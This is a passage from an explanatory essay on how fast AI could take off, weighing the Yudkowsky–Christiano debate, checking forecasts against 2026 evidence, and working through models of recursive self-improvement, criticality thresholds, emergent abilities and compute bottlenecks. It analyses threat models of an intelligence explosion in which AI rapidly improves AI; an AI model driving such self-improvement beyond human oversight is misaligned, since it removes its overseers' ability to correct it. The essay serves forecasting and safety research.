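Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming by default, without argument, that results vary smoothly with design. In a nuclear pile, a tiny change in k can have an enormous effect. Yudkowsky added that "before" could mean five days before rather than five years. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution. He concluded that AI might be mediocre at self-improvement only a month before it was great at it. That figure depends on how evolutionary time is converted into AI development time, and he gave no rule for the conversion.

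A reader of the dialogues explained Yudkowsky's position by comparing AI to a steam locomotive. If an important part is missing, the locomotive moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps one kilometre an hour. Once someone fits the part, it accelerates to a hundred. It passes through twenty on the way but doesn't stay at that speed for a year. Similarly, an almost complete AI might have almost no effect.

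Another reader pointed out that actual steam engines developed very differently. The first ones were inefficient pumps, and they needed many improvements before they could move their own weight. A third reader, defending Yudkowsky, replied that the first nuclear bombs were also feeble compared with later ones but were still devastating. The capability of a first working version depends on the technology, and it need not be modest.

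Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that works only after somebody tells its developers about a particular training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he didn't expect it at the leading edge of a field, where developers have already made the easy gains. He also argued that if a prototype could take off in a day, one that could take off in a month would have existed years earlier and taken off first.

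This is a good argument if many well-funded groups are working on every promising design. Yudkowsky doubted that they would be. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear pile were unprecedented prototypes, and people had spent little on them compared with transport and military research. In the same way, companies could invest a trillion dollars in AI while the decisive design came from an odd project that received little of the money.

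AI research itself might also progress less smoothly than AI as a whole. One reader suggested that designing better AIs could be a relatively narrow task, and that narrow tasks tend to improve in bursts. Averaging over thousands of tasks hides the bursts, so a smooth overall trend is weak evidence about any particular task. The reader also worried that only the last step from nearly human to superhuman would matter, and that AI developers were far from making full use of the hardware they had. The reader thought that any two of these three things, if true, would be enough for a fast takeoff with little warning.

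This weakens the evidence from general trends, but not from measurements of AI research itself. If AI research is the task that matters, people should measure how much of it AI can do. Yudkowsky was sceptical about measuring AI progress at all and asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task takes, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of spending. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting to know but saw no reason to think it mattered.

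Christiano accepted that extrapolation would fail under some conditions. He thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then suddenly started. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if total investment in AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. In both cases, AI's ability could have grown smoothly beforehand, and the jump would come from a sudden increase in its use or funding.

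### Christiano's predictions in 2026

In the 2022 discussion with Soares and Bensinger, Christiano made several predictions about roughly the next five years. That period isn't quite over, but most of the predictions have held up well so far.

Christiano expected AIs that did AI research to work roughly as human programmers and researchers do, taking small steps and trying many things, with a lot of human oversight. He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's older idea that people are bad at programming because they lack a "codic cortex", a brain area for code like the one for vision, and that an AI might have one. In 2026 AIs write much of the code for AI research, and they use the same programming languages and tools as people. Christiano was less right in expecting them to rely heavily on imitating humans, since developers now also train models extensively on whether their attempts succeed.

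Christiano also predicted that AI would become more useful along fairly smooth trend lines, without odd behaviour near a threshold. METR's task-length curve fits this prediction. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier also fits, because he had expected acceleration. He was only partly right that standard benchmarks would continue to show the pace of research, because Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise an acceleration only in retrospect.

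Christiano's most specific prediction was that by the time AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar AI systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median guess was about $1 trillion. If we take METR's estimate as the doubling, at least one company has reached that point. Companies do sell closely related models to customers in many other fields, so Christiano was right that the technology would not be confined to AI research. The amount is harder to check from revenue because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021, competing companies may earn much less than their products are worth to customers. A billion users who each got $200 of benefit a year would be enough for the lower end of the prediction. That seems plausible, but the $1 trillion figure is much less certain.

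Christiano expected the most powerful AIs to come from large companies with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and they do. He thought a single innovation would typically reduce the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, rather than a hundred. He also gave a 50% chance that most progress would come from larger networks, better training data and objectives, better architectures, and teams of models. This also looks correct, but the categories are so broad that the prediction would have been hard to get wrong.

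He was much less accurate about how quickly AI would improve. In a comment on the 2021 dialogues, he expected continuous progress in areas such as theorem proving and automated research, but didn't think AI would reach human level in them within five years. Five years later, AI has far surpassed that level in theorem proving, although it still seems unable to do all the work of AI researchers. The one bet that Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on was also about mathematics. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky thought AI was slightly more likely to win the International Mathematical Olympiad by the middle of the decade than Christiano did, and that a win should move people a little towards his view. AI models reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

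These misses matter for Christiano's forecasts of takeoff speed, which rely on the pace of earlier progress. If that pace was faster than he thought, AI-driven progress should start faster too. The misses don't refute his claim that trends will be smooth, because progress can be rapid without a jump.

The less likely Yudkowsky and Soares would have considered the outcomes that Christiano's side correctly predicted, the more those outcomes count against them. Christiano said that if they agreed with him about the next five years, neither side should cite those years as evidence against the other. Soares offered no competing list of predictions. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming model, stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Someone who considers such a wide range of outcomes plausible is rarely proved wrong,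 but gives steady progress a lower probability than someone who expects it. If, for example, Christiano's view made the actual record 70% likely and Yudkowsky's made it 35% likely, someone who initially considered the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about 33%.

### Do early jumps count as evidence?

If steady progress before the threshold tells us little about takeoff, sudden progress before it should tell us little too. Yet Yudkowsky has cited early jumps as support for his position. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind. As MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) describes, it trained without any human games, ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. ("Foom" is a nickname for an extremely fast takeoff.)

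Yudkowsky thought this counted against Hanson in several ways. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, the need for accumulated knowledge should have held AI back, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Hanson also expected an AI for any one field to need many components from many companies, which would prevent one laboratory from getting far ahead. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* points out that the program was much simpler than that. AI had also gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in about two years, without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid gains.

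In a response that MIRI (2017) noted in a newsletter, Hanson objected that one capable system built mainly around one simple tool is weak evidence about how complex a broadly capable AI has to be. He thought people should look at the complexity of the strongest and broadest systems available, even if still far from human level.

The language models that came later are a better test by that standard, and they offer some support for each side. Developers build them around a fairly simple design that works in many fields, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But most of the models' knowledge comes from human writing, so they depend on accumulated culture in a way that AlphaGo Zero did not.

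Christiano attributed the jump in Go to greater effort. Before DeepMind, individuals or small teams wrote the best Go programs, so a large laboratory could make rapid progress. He guessed that a plot of playing strength against research spending would show a reasonable trend, but said he didn't know the details. The writer Gwern Branwen, whose comment Alexander quotes, objected that the older kind of program had stagnated well below the level of human champions. He argued that the trend continued only because someone found a new method, and that nothing about the trend guaranteed anyone would.

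Bensinger answered the charge of inconsistency in 2022. He said it would be bizarre to cite AlphaGo Zero if Yudkowsky had argued that nothing impressive would happen before AI reached human level. But Yudkowsky's argument had several parts, including the claims that human abilities are easy to improve on, that simple algorithms can go a long way, and that a system can surpass human culture without first accumulating it slowly. Success at Go supports these claims, at least a little, without showing anything about self-improvement.

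Yudkowsky's own explanation was similar. He had emphasised self-improvement in the debate with Hanson, but people could still learn something about the speed of progress without it. If AI can improve this quickly before it improves itself, self-improvement should only make it faster, but slow progress without self-improvement puts no upper limit on how fast progress would be with it.

This does justify giving early jumps more weight than early steadiness, but it doesn't justify ignoring steadiness. Suppose a given field has a 30% chance of a jump like the one in Go if takeoff will be fast, and a 10% chance if it will be gradual. Seeing a jump then triples the odds of a fast takeoff, raising its probability from 50% to 75%. Seeing no jump multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, lowering the probability from 50% to 44%. Ten independent fields without a jump would lower it to about 7%. Real fields of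 AI are far from independent because they share methods and hardware, so the actual effect would be much smaller. Still, anyone who counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a fast takeoff has to count steady progress in other fields as evidence against it.

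## In mathematical models, can a critical point be seen coming?

Fermi's team could predict when their pile would go critical because they had an equation and knew which quantity to put into it. Several researchers have written equations for AI that improves AI. In each equation, progress speeds itself up once some number exceeds 1, so people could see the threshold coming if they could measure that number while it was still below 1.

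One of the simplest models covers only software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the stock of computers stayed the same. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of computing can do, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of AIs doing the research.

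### Returns to software research

The outcome depends on the returns to software research, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 1, cumulative research has to double for efficiency to double, so each doubling needs twice as much new research as the one before. But the previous doubling also made the AI workforce twice as productive, so each doubling takes the same time and efficiency grows at a steady rate.

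If r is 2, the total has to grow by only 41% for each doubling of efficiency. The next doubling then needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, and a workforce that is twice as productive finishes it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple. The next doubling needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long. In general,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

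The table shows how many months each of five successive doublings would take if the first took a year.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

If r is below 1, Good's intelligence explosion doesn't follow even when AI does all the research. Progress continues, but it keeps getting slower.

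Progress doesn't change abruptly as r passes 1, either. If r were 1.02, twenty doublings would take almost eighteen years, and the next one would still take about nine months. Efficiency would have grown a millionfold by then, but the acceleration would have been hard to tell from ordinary variation in the pace of research.

Davidson's central estimate of r in 2025 was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and the explosion would end almost immediately. At 3.6, each doubling would take about 60% as long as the last.

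People can estimate r before takeoff because human researchers already work on the same software. In this way, r resembles the k that Fermi's team calculated for an infinite pile from experiments on small ones. We can tell from either number whether there is a threshold to reach, but not how close it is. If r is above 1, AI will cross the threshold at or before the point where it does all the research. This assumes that research by AIs counts the same as research by people, and that r doesn't change much as the software improves.

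*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if software efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The calculation is simple in principle, but the data are a problem. The paper cites one estimate that efficiency triples every year and another that it grows tenfold, and these differ partly because they cover different stages of development. If research effort has grown 3.3-fold a year, as the number of AI chips has, r is about 0.9 on the first estimate and 1.9 on the second.

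*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to this kind of weakness, arguing that empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. That seems right. The quantity can be measured in principle, but nobody has yet measured it well enough to tell whether it is above or below 1.

### How strong is the feedback before full automation?

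r describes what happens once AI does all the research. To find out how close AI is to the threshold today, one also has to know how much AI contributes to research now. Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three steps and multiply their strengths. Research effort produces more efficient software, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The loop is strong enough if

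r × (effort gained per 1% of capability) × (capability gained per 1% of efficiency) > 1

with both gains in percent. Suppose that r is 1.2, that 1% more efficiency makes AI 1% more capable, and that 1% more capability adds 0.5% to research effort. The product is 0.6. AI is speeding up research, but if companies stopped adding people and computers, growth would gradually slow down. If AI's contribution to research effort rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, the product would be 1.08 and growth would speed up without any additions. In practice, companies keep adding both, which hides the turning point.

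The paper roughly calculates where AI stands, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It finds that the loop is strong enough if one more point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of the necessary strength. The paper also says there is ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

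These figures are a first attempt. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose". They say the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable, which is what the 9% describes. The 15% threshold also depends on r. If r were 50% larger than the calculation assumes, the threshold would fall to 10%, barely above the current 9%.

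The location of the threshold also depends on how research tasks depend on one another. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which growth becomes explosive once AI automates only 13% of tasks. But if people still have to do the other 87% as before, the whole process becomes only about 15% faster.

The two results differ so much because the 13% model assumes there are no bottlenecks. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more output from AI's tasks can always make up for less output from people's. The column acknowledges this and calls bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. With bottlenecks, adding AI workers helps less and less, and AI-driven growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Early on, the two assumptions can be hard to tell apart, because output from people's tasks is not yet scarce enough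 to limit growth.

Even a correctly measured value above 1 might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI greatly improves one part of the development process while the rest limits overall progress. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that procedure ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, but making it ten times as efficient again cuts the total only to 50.5. The first improvement nearly doubles overall efficiency, and the second adds less than 10%. Somebody who measured the loop during the first improvement could easily mistake a spurt for the start of a takeoff.

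AI might also take off only in a narrow sense. It could become extraordinarily good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result, while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. The loop requires only the first ability, so measuring the loop would correctly show that AI research was accelerating, but not whether AI was about to transform the rest of the economy.

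Slower loops also run outside the laboratory. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more computers and data, which make AI more capable. These loops add to the software loop, so AI development as a whole could pass the threshold even if r is below 1, and anyone measuring only the software loop would miss it.

### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route, asking what happens to a small lead. Imagine two identical AI companies, one of which happens to find an extra improvement. If feedback is weak, the other company catches up, because the leader is now working on harder problems. If feedback is strong, the leader's better AI more than makes up for the harder problems and the gap grows. Burtsev's reproduction number, R, determines which of these happens:

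R = feedback gain × fraction that survives development / rate at which research gets harder

For example, suppose an improvement would make research 6% more productive if the company could use all of it. The company loses half of the benefit because people can't review the AI's work quickly enough or some of the work fails in testing, which leaves 3%. If the same improvement makes further progress 2% harder, R is 1.5 and the lead grows. If it makes further progress 4% harder, R is 0.75 and the lead shrinks.

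This formula has no term for the AI's level of ability. A company could push R above 1 without a better model, by getting more of the AI's useful work into the next model. Burtsev points out that a process involving many people can pass on most of the benefit, while a highly autonomous one can waste most of it. The criticality threshold therefore need not coincide with human-level automation of research or any other milestone.

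The formula doesn't include the speed of progress either. Extra money and computers make the leader's AI improve faster, but they also bring on the harder problems sooner, so in the basic model R stays the same. Fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for R to exceed 1, since a company could be progressing very quickly with an R of 0.5 or slowly with an R of 1.1.

Growth changes smoothly as R crosses the threshold. Just above it, a lead grows at a rate roughly proportional to R − 1, which starts from zero. With the values Burtsev uses for the start of his scenarios, a lead would take about 87 years to double if R were 1.1, which would be too slow to notice on a graph of AI progress.

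His scenarios show how much can depend on feedback that is hard to see at first. He places AGI halfway between today's AI and the limit of the current research approach, and superintelligence 80% of the way there. The table gives the results for increasing amounts of feedback, with starting values of R that follow from his formula.

| Feedback gain | R at the start | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
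|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 (weak) | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 (strong) | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

All five cases begin with the same ability and the same baseline speed of research, so an observer could not use either to predict which future to expect, but could use R. In the strong case, R is already far above 1 at the start, four and a half years before AGI.

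In the weak case, R passes 1 about 11% of the way to the limit, peaks at roughly 1.06, and falls below 1 again at about 30%. The process is subcritical by the time AI reaches AGI, and it stays that way. Yet the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 11.8 years instead of 72, because feedback still makes research much faster even when it is too weak to make small leads grow. Someone who first checked R at AGI would find it below 1 and might wrongly conclude that the rest would be slow.

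These are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the feedback gains to produce different kinds of behaviour, and says there are no direct estimates of them, of how quickly research gets harder, or of how the surviving fraction changes with ability. He took the 24 years from expert surveys that put AGI around 2050. If that baseline were 12 years, the 72 years without feedback would become 36. He also assumed a fixed limit to the research approach, which guarantees that R eventually falls. A major discovery could extend the limit and raise R again.

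R also puts a limit on how fast a lead can grow. An improvement has to go through development before it can help with the next one, and Burtsev assumes that this takes half a year. However quickly the research goes, the growth rate of a lead cannot exceed

ln(R) / delay

A lead can therefore grow at most R-fold during each delay. If the delay is six months, a small lead takes at least about ten months to double when R is 1.5, and about four when R is 3. Shortening the delay can matter more than raising R. If the delay fell from six months to one, a lead with an R of 1.5 could double in less than two months. The delay plays much the same role as the generation time in a pile.

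A company that measured only its own R could wrongly conclude that AI progress was below the threshold, because companies learn from each other. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Each company's own R is 0.7, but R for the two together is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

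Burtsev gives an example in which three companies that exchange a lot of knowledge go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, although none of them initially has an R above 1 by itself. In his example with more secretive companies, it takes 6.1 years. He chose these numbers too, but in general, an estimate from inside one company can be too low by whatever that company gains from everyone else.

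### Is there a vertical asymptote?

If r is above 1 in Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. With r at 2 and a first doubling that takes a year, all of them would be complete in about 41 months. On a graph, efficiency would rise towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The model only has to fit until growth reaches some limit that the model leaves out.

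Ord objects that the asymptote depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI can't use an improvement until it is finished. If each round of improvement takes three months, there are only four rounds in a year, and each multiplies ability by a finite amount. For example, if the first round doubles ability and the next three multiply it by 4, 16 and 256, AI is 32,768 times as capable after a year. If this pattern continued, ability would grow faster than any exponential but would still be finite on every date.

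An asymptote requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the work behind Moore's law. Each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next, so if the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many take four years in total.

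Generation times can shrink towards zero without producing an asymptote. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the first hundred take about 5.2 years and the first thousand about 7.5. The total keeps growing without limit, so there is no asymptote. Ord proves that an asymptote requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the improvements add up to an infinite one. If the generation times shrink fast enough, even adding the same small amount in each generation leads to an asymptote.

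Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but repeating that without changing the model would soon stop helping. He therefore expects growth to speed up as AI shortens generation times, settle into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and then flatten out near some limit.

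This rules out very little that matters for safety. If ability doubled every month during the fast exponential, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord notes that even a tenfold speedup of human-speed progress would fit a decade of progress into each year, without changing the shape of the curve.

Suppose AI's ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. According to Ord, this acceleration is not a sign that growth is heading for an asymptote, though readers of the economic models might take it as one. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, AI would be about 310 times as capable after a year, but its ability would never become infinite.

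Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. This affects every number in these models, because whether growth ends in an asymptote depends on returns all the way up, and returns could rise or fall later. He still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it.

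This is a serious problem for predicting an asymptote, but less of one for predicting a fast takeoff, which needs only a large finite gain. If the first doubling took a year and r stayed at 1.2 for ten doublings, efficiency would grow about a thousandfold in a little over six years. At an r of 2, it would take a little over three. Later changes in r wouldn't affect these times. We would still have to assume that an r measured today will hold for the next ten doublings, which is uncertain but a much weaker assumption than that it will hold for all future doublings.

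The choice of scale can also mislead. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. Progress may therefore look steady partly because of the scale used to measure it.

A curve can also shoot upwards when the underlying improvement is small. An AI that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in a hundred tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in a thousand. If accuracy then rises by another tenth of a percentage point, to 100%, the AI never fails and the number of tasks between failures becomes infinite. Ord warns that METR's task-length measure is somewhat like this. If it went to infinity, that would show only that AI could do the kinds of task in the test without failing.

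### What could people measure in advance?

To find out whether a threshold exists, people would need to know r and whether anything besides research effort would limit AI progress. Several independent estimates of r well above 1 would be good evidence that full automation would take AI past the threshold, while an r well below 1 would be good evidence that software alone could not, although more money and computers might still make up the difference. Estimating r requires knowing how fast research effort is growing as well as how fast AI is improving. If efficiency triples every year, r is about 1.6 if effort doubles every year, but only 0.8 if it quadruples.

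Locating the threshold requires repeated measurements of the loop's current strength. Cunningham and colleagues say that tracking this number and extrapolating when it might cross 1 is arguably the most important empirical task. Fermi's team did much the same when they plotted a quantity that would reach zero at the critical layer. If the gain per index point rose from 9% to 11% over a year, a straight-line extrapolation would reach 15% two years later.

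But Fermi's line gave the right layer because k rose smoothly with each added layer. AI's contribution to research might instead rise quickly when a model learns a missing skill, or level off when people can't check its work fast enough. An estimate of R would also have to include what companies learn from each other. Measuring AI's capability would not be enough, because in Burtsev's model R can be above or below 1 at the same level of capability.

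The speed beyond the threshold is the hardest thing to learn in advance, but some of what determines it can be measured now. Companies can time how long an improvement takes to reach the next model. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report this, especially for the main stages of training. Today's delay is only a rough guide, because AI could shorten it. It would be more useful to know which steps AI can't speed up, much as physicists measured the delayed neutrons separately. Even with a good estimate of the shortest possible delay, predicting the speed would also require knowing R, which could keep rising after the threshold is crossed.

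Most of the data that would help is inside AI companies. Burtsev wants data on how much a better AI raises the productivity of later research, and how much of that gain carries over to the next model. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also want to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI models, which they need to calculate how fast research effort is growing. They found no public data about how much companies spend on running AI models.

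## Do trained models behave as the analogies suggest?

If AI develops as intelligence did between apes and humans, a model that improves smoothly may suddenly gain an important ability. If AI behaves like a nuclear pile, its improvements will at some point lead to enough further ones to keep the process going. Either could happen without the other. Researchers can look for both in the large neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of data.

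### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger ones did much better. Testing only the smaller models would have given no warning of this improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of emergent abilities. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, credits the 2022 paper with making the idea of a "phase transition" in AI more than a metaphor.

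Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit number right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole number right rises from 0.1% to 35%. Smoother measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, improved steadily and predictably as models grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a test reports only whether a model's score is above a pass mark. The result can go from fail to pass in one step while the score rises gradually.

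Later work suggests that scoring explains only some of the jumps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations, sometimes within a single training run. Nobody yet knows how to tell which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sharp transitions in small models too.

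Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that abilities appear once the loss falls to a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains even with continuous measures. Lu and colleagues were more sceptical, attributing the apparent jumps to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the related argument that the ability to learn from examples improves predictably with size. If so, some of the jumps might have been foreseeable.

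Du's finding helps forecasters only with abilities that some model already has. Loss falls predictably as developers use more computing power, so once one model has passed the tipping point for an ability, they can estimate when another will. They can't do this for an ability that no model has yet, because they don't know its tipping point. Fermi knew that his pile would go critical when k reached 1, but an AI developer who can predict next year's loss to two decimal places may still not know which new abilities will come with it.

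### Reliability on long tasks

AI can also cross a practical threshold without a feedback loop or any sudden change inside the model. Suppose a task takes 500 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 61% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 500 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
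|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 8% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 61% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 95% | 6,931 |

An employer would find the first AI useless for this task and the third one valuable. But the task length in the last column rises smoothly, growing tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold. Someone who had followed that length could have predicted roughly when AIs would be able to complete a 500-step task. METR's task-length curve is similar to the last column because it measures the length of task that AIs complete half the time.

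Real AIs can notice and correct some of their mistakes. An AI that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable at each step. Learning to check its work could take an AI from almost never finishing the task to usually finishing it, even if it made mistakes as often as before. A forecaster who measured only how often it made mistakes would miss this improvement.

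AI research involves long tasks too. If a typical project takes 500 steps, AI could go quickly from finishing hardly any projects alone to finishing most of them. Research automation would then rise suddenly, as threshold proponents expect. People could still predict the rise by measuring AI's reliability on shorter pieces of research, including how often it corrects itself.

### Smooth indexes and abrupt benchmarks

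Broad measures of AI progress have risen fairly smoothly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The curve has no obvious jump, but extrapolating from the earlier rate would still have badly underestimated later progress. Over two years, doubling every seven months gives an 11-fold increase, while doubling every three months gives a 256-fold increase.

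Chan and colleagues project that if the faster trend continues, AI will be able to do tasks that would take a person several months by mid-2028. This goes far beyond what anyone has measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, and that METR warns against using the current version of them to measure anything longer.

Progress on a single benchmark can look much more abrupt, as it did on the tasks that Wei and colleagues studied. Some of this contrast comes from how people make benchmarks. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test start near zero. Once the test is public, developers can also work on the skills it requires. An index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, smooths out the jumps because scores on different tests rise steeply at different times. A steep rise on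 one test is therefore weak evidence that AI as a whole jumped.

AI research needs many skills, which is a reason to expect its automation to progress like the index. But if one missing skill holds back all the others, research automation could rise abruptly when AI acquires that skill, even without an unusual change in the index.

### What does the feedback loop consist of?

Yudkowsky's seed AI would have improved itself by rewriting its own program. A trained model's abilities depend instead on billions of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. Nobody knows how to improve these much by editing them directly. AI can edit the much shorter code that defines the network and its training, but those edits can improve only models trained afterwards.

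An online discussion, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes two kinds. In the "easy" kind, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the "hard" kind, a model rebuilds itself to run more efficiently and keeps its memories and goals. Soares thought self-improvement might not become relevant until after the period of greatest danger, because it is harder to start in a huge, opaque model than in a cleanly designed mind. This makes the nuclear pile a worse analogy for today's AI than for the AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he first used it.

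AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, is an early example of the loop in which AI speeds up AI development. It found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). For the loop to sustain itself, AlphaEvolve's successor would also have to be better at finding such improvements, by enough to make up for the easy ones being gone.

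Each trip has several steps, which need computing power (compute) for different purposes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes compute for training, for experiments and for running the AIs that do the research.

Generating ideas and writing code is fast, and AI labour could become extremely plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a day. That is enough to do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AIs have already reached expert level and cost no more to run than they do now.

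**Experiments.** Ideas have to be tested, and an experiment takes as long to run however quickly an AI designed it. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Less than 10% of that went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. The final runs' share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

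**Data.** Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers increasingly have models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result at once, but biology may need slow and expensive real-world tests. Even if AI needed millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, Forethought doubts that this would stop an explosion from accelerating. AI research itself is well suited to learning from attempts, since AIs can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved.

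The main training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Companies have reason to avoid much longer runs, because the methods and hardware would be outdated by the end. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expected the longest runs to stop getting longer by around 2027.

Developers can improve a model after its initial training by training it further or giving it better tools and instructions, and they can use the result almost immediately. These improvements allow the fastest cycles of the feedback loop, but Ord expects them to reach their limits quickly.

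### Could scarce compute keep k below 1?

Sceptics argue that even unlimited AI labour would soon run short of experiments. Researchers can't work out in their heads which training method is best, and each experiment uses compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) restates the objection with a formula from economics:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

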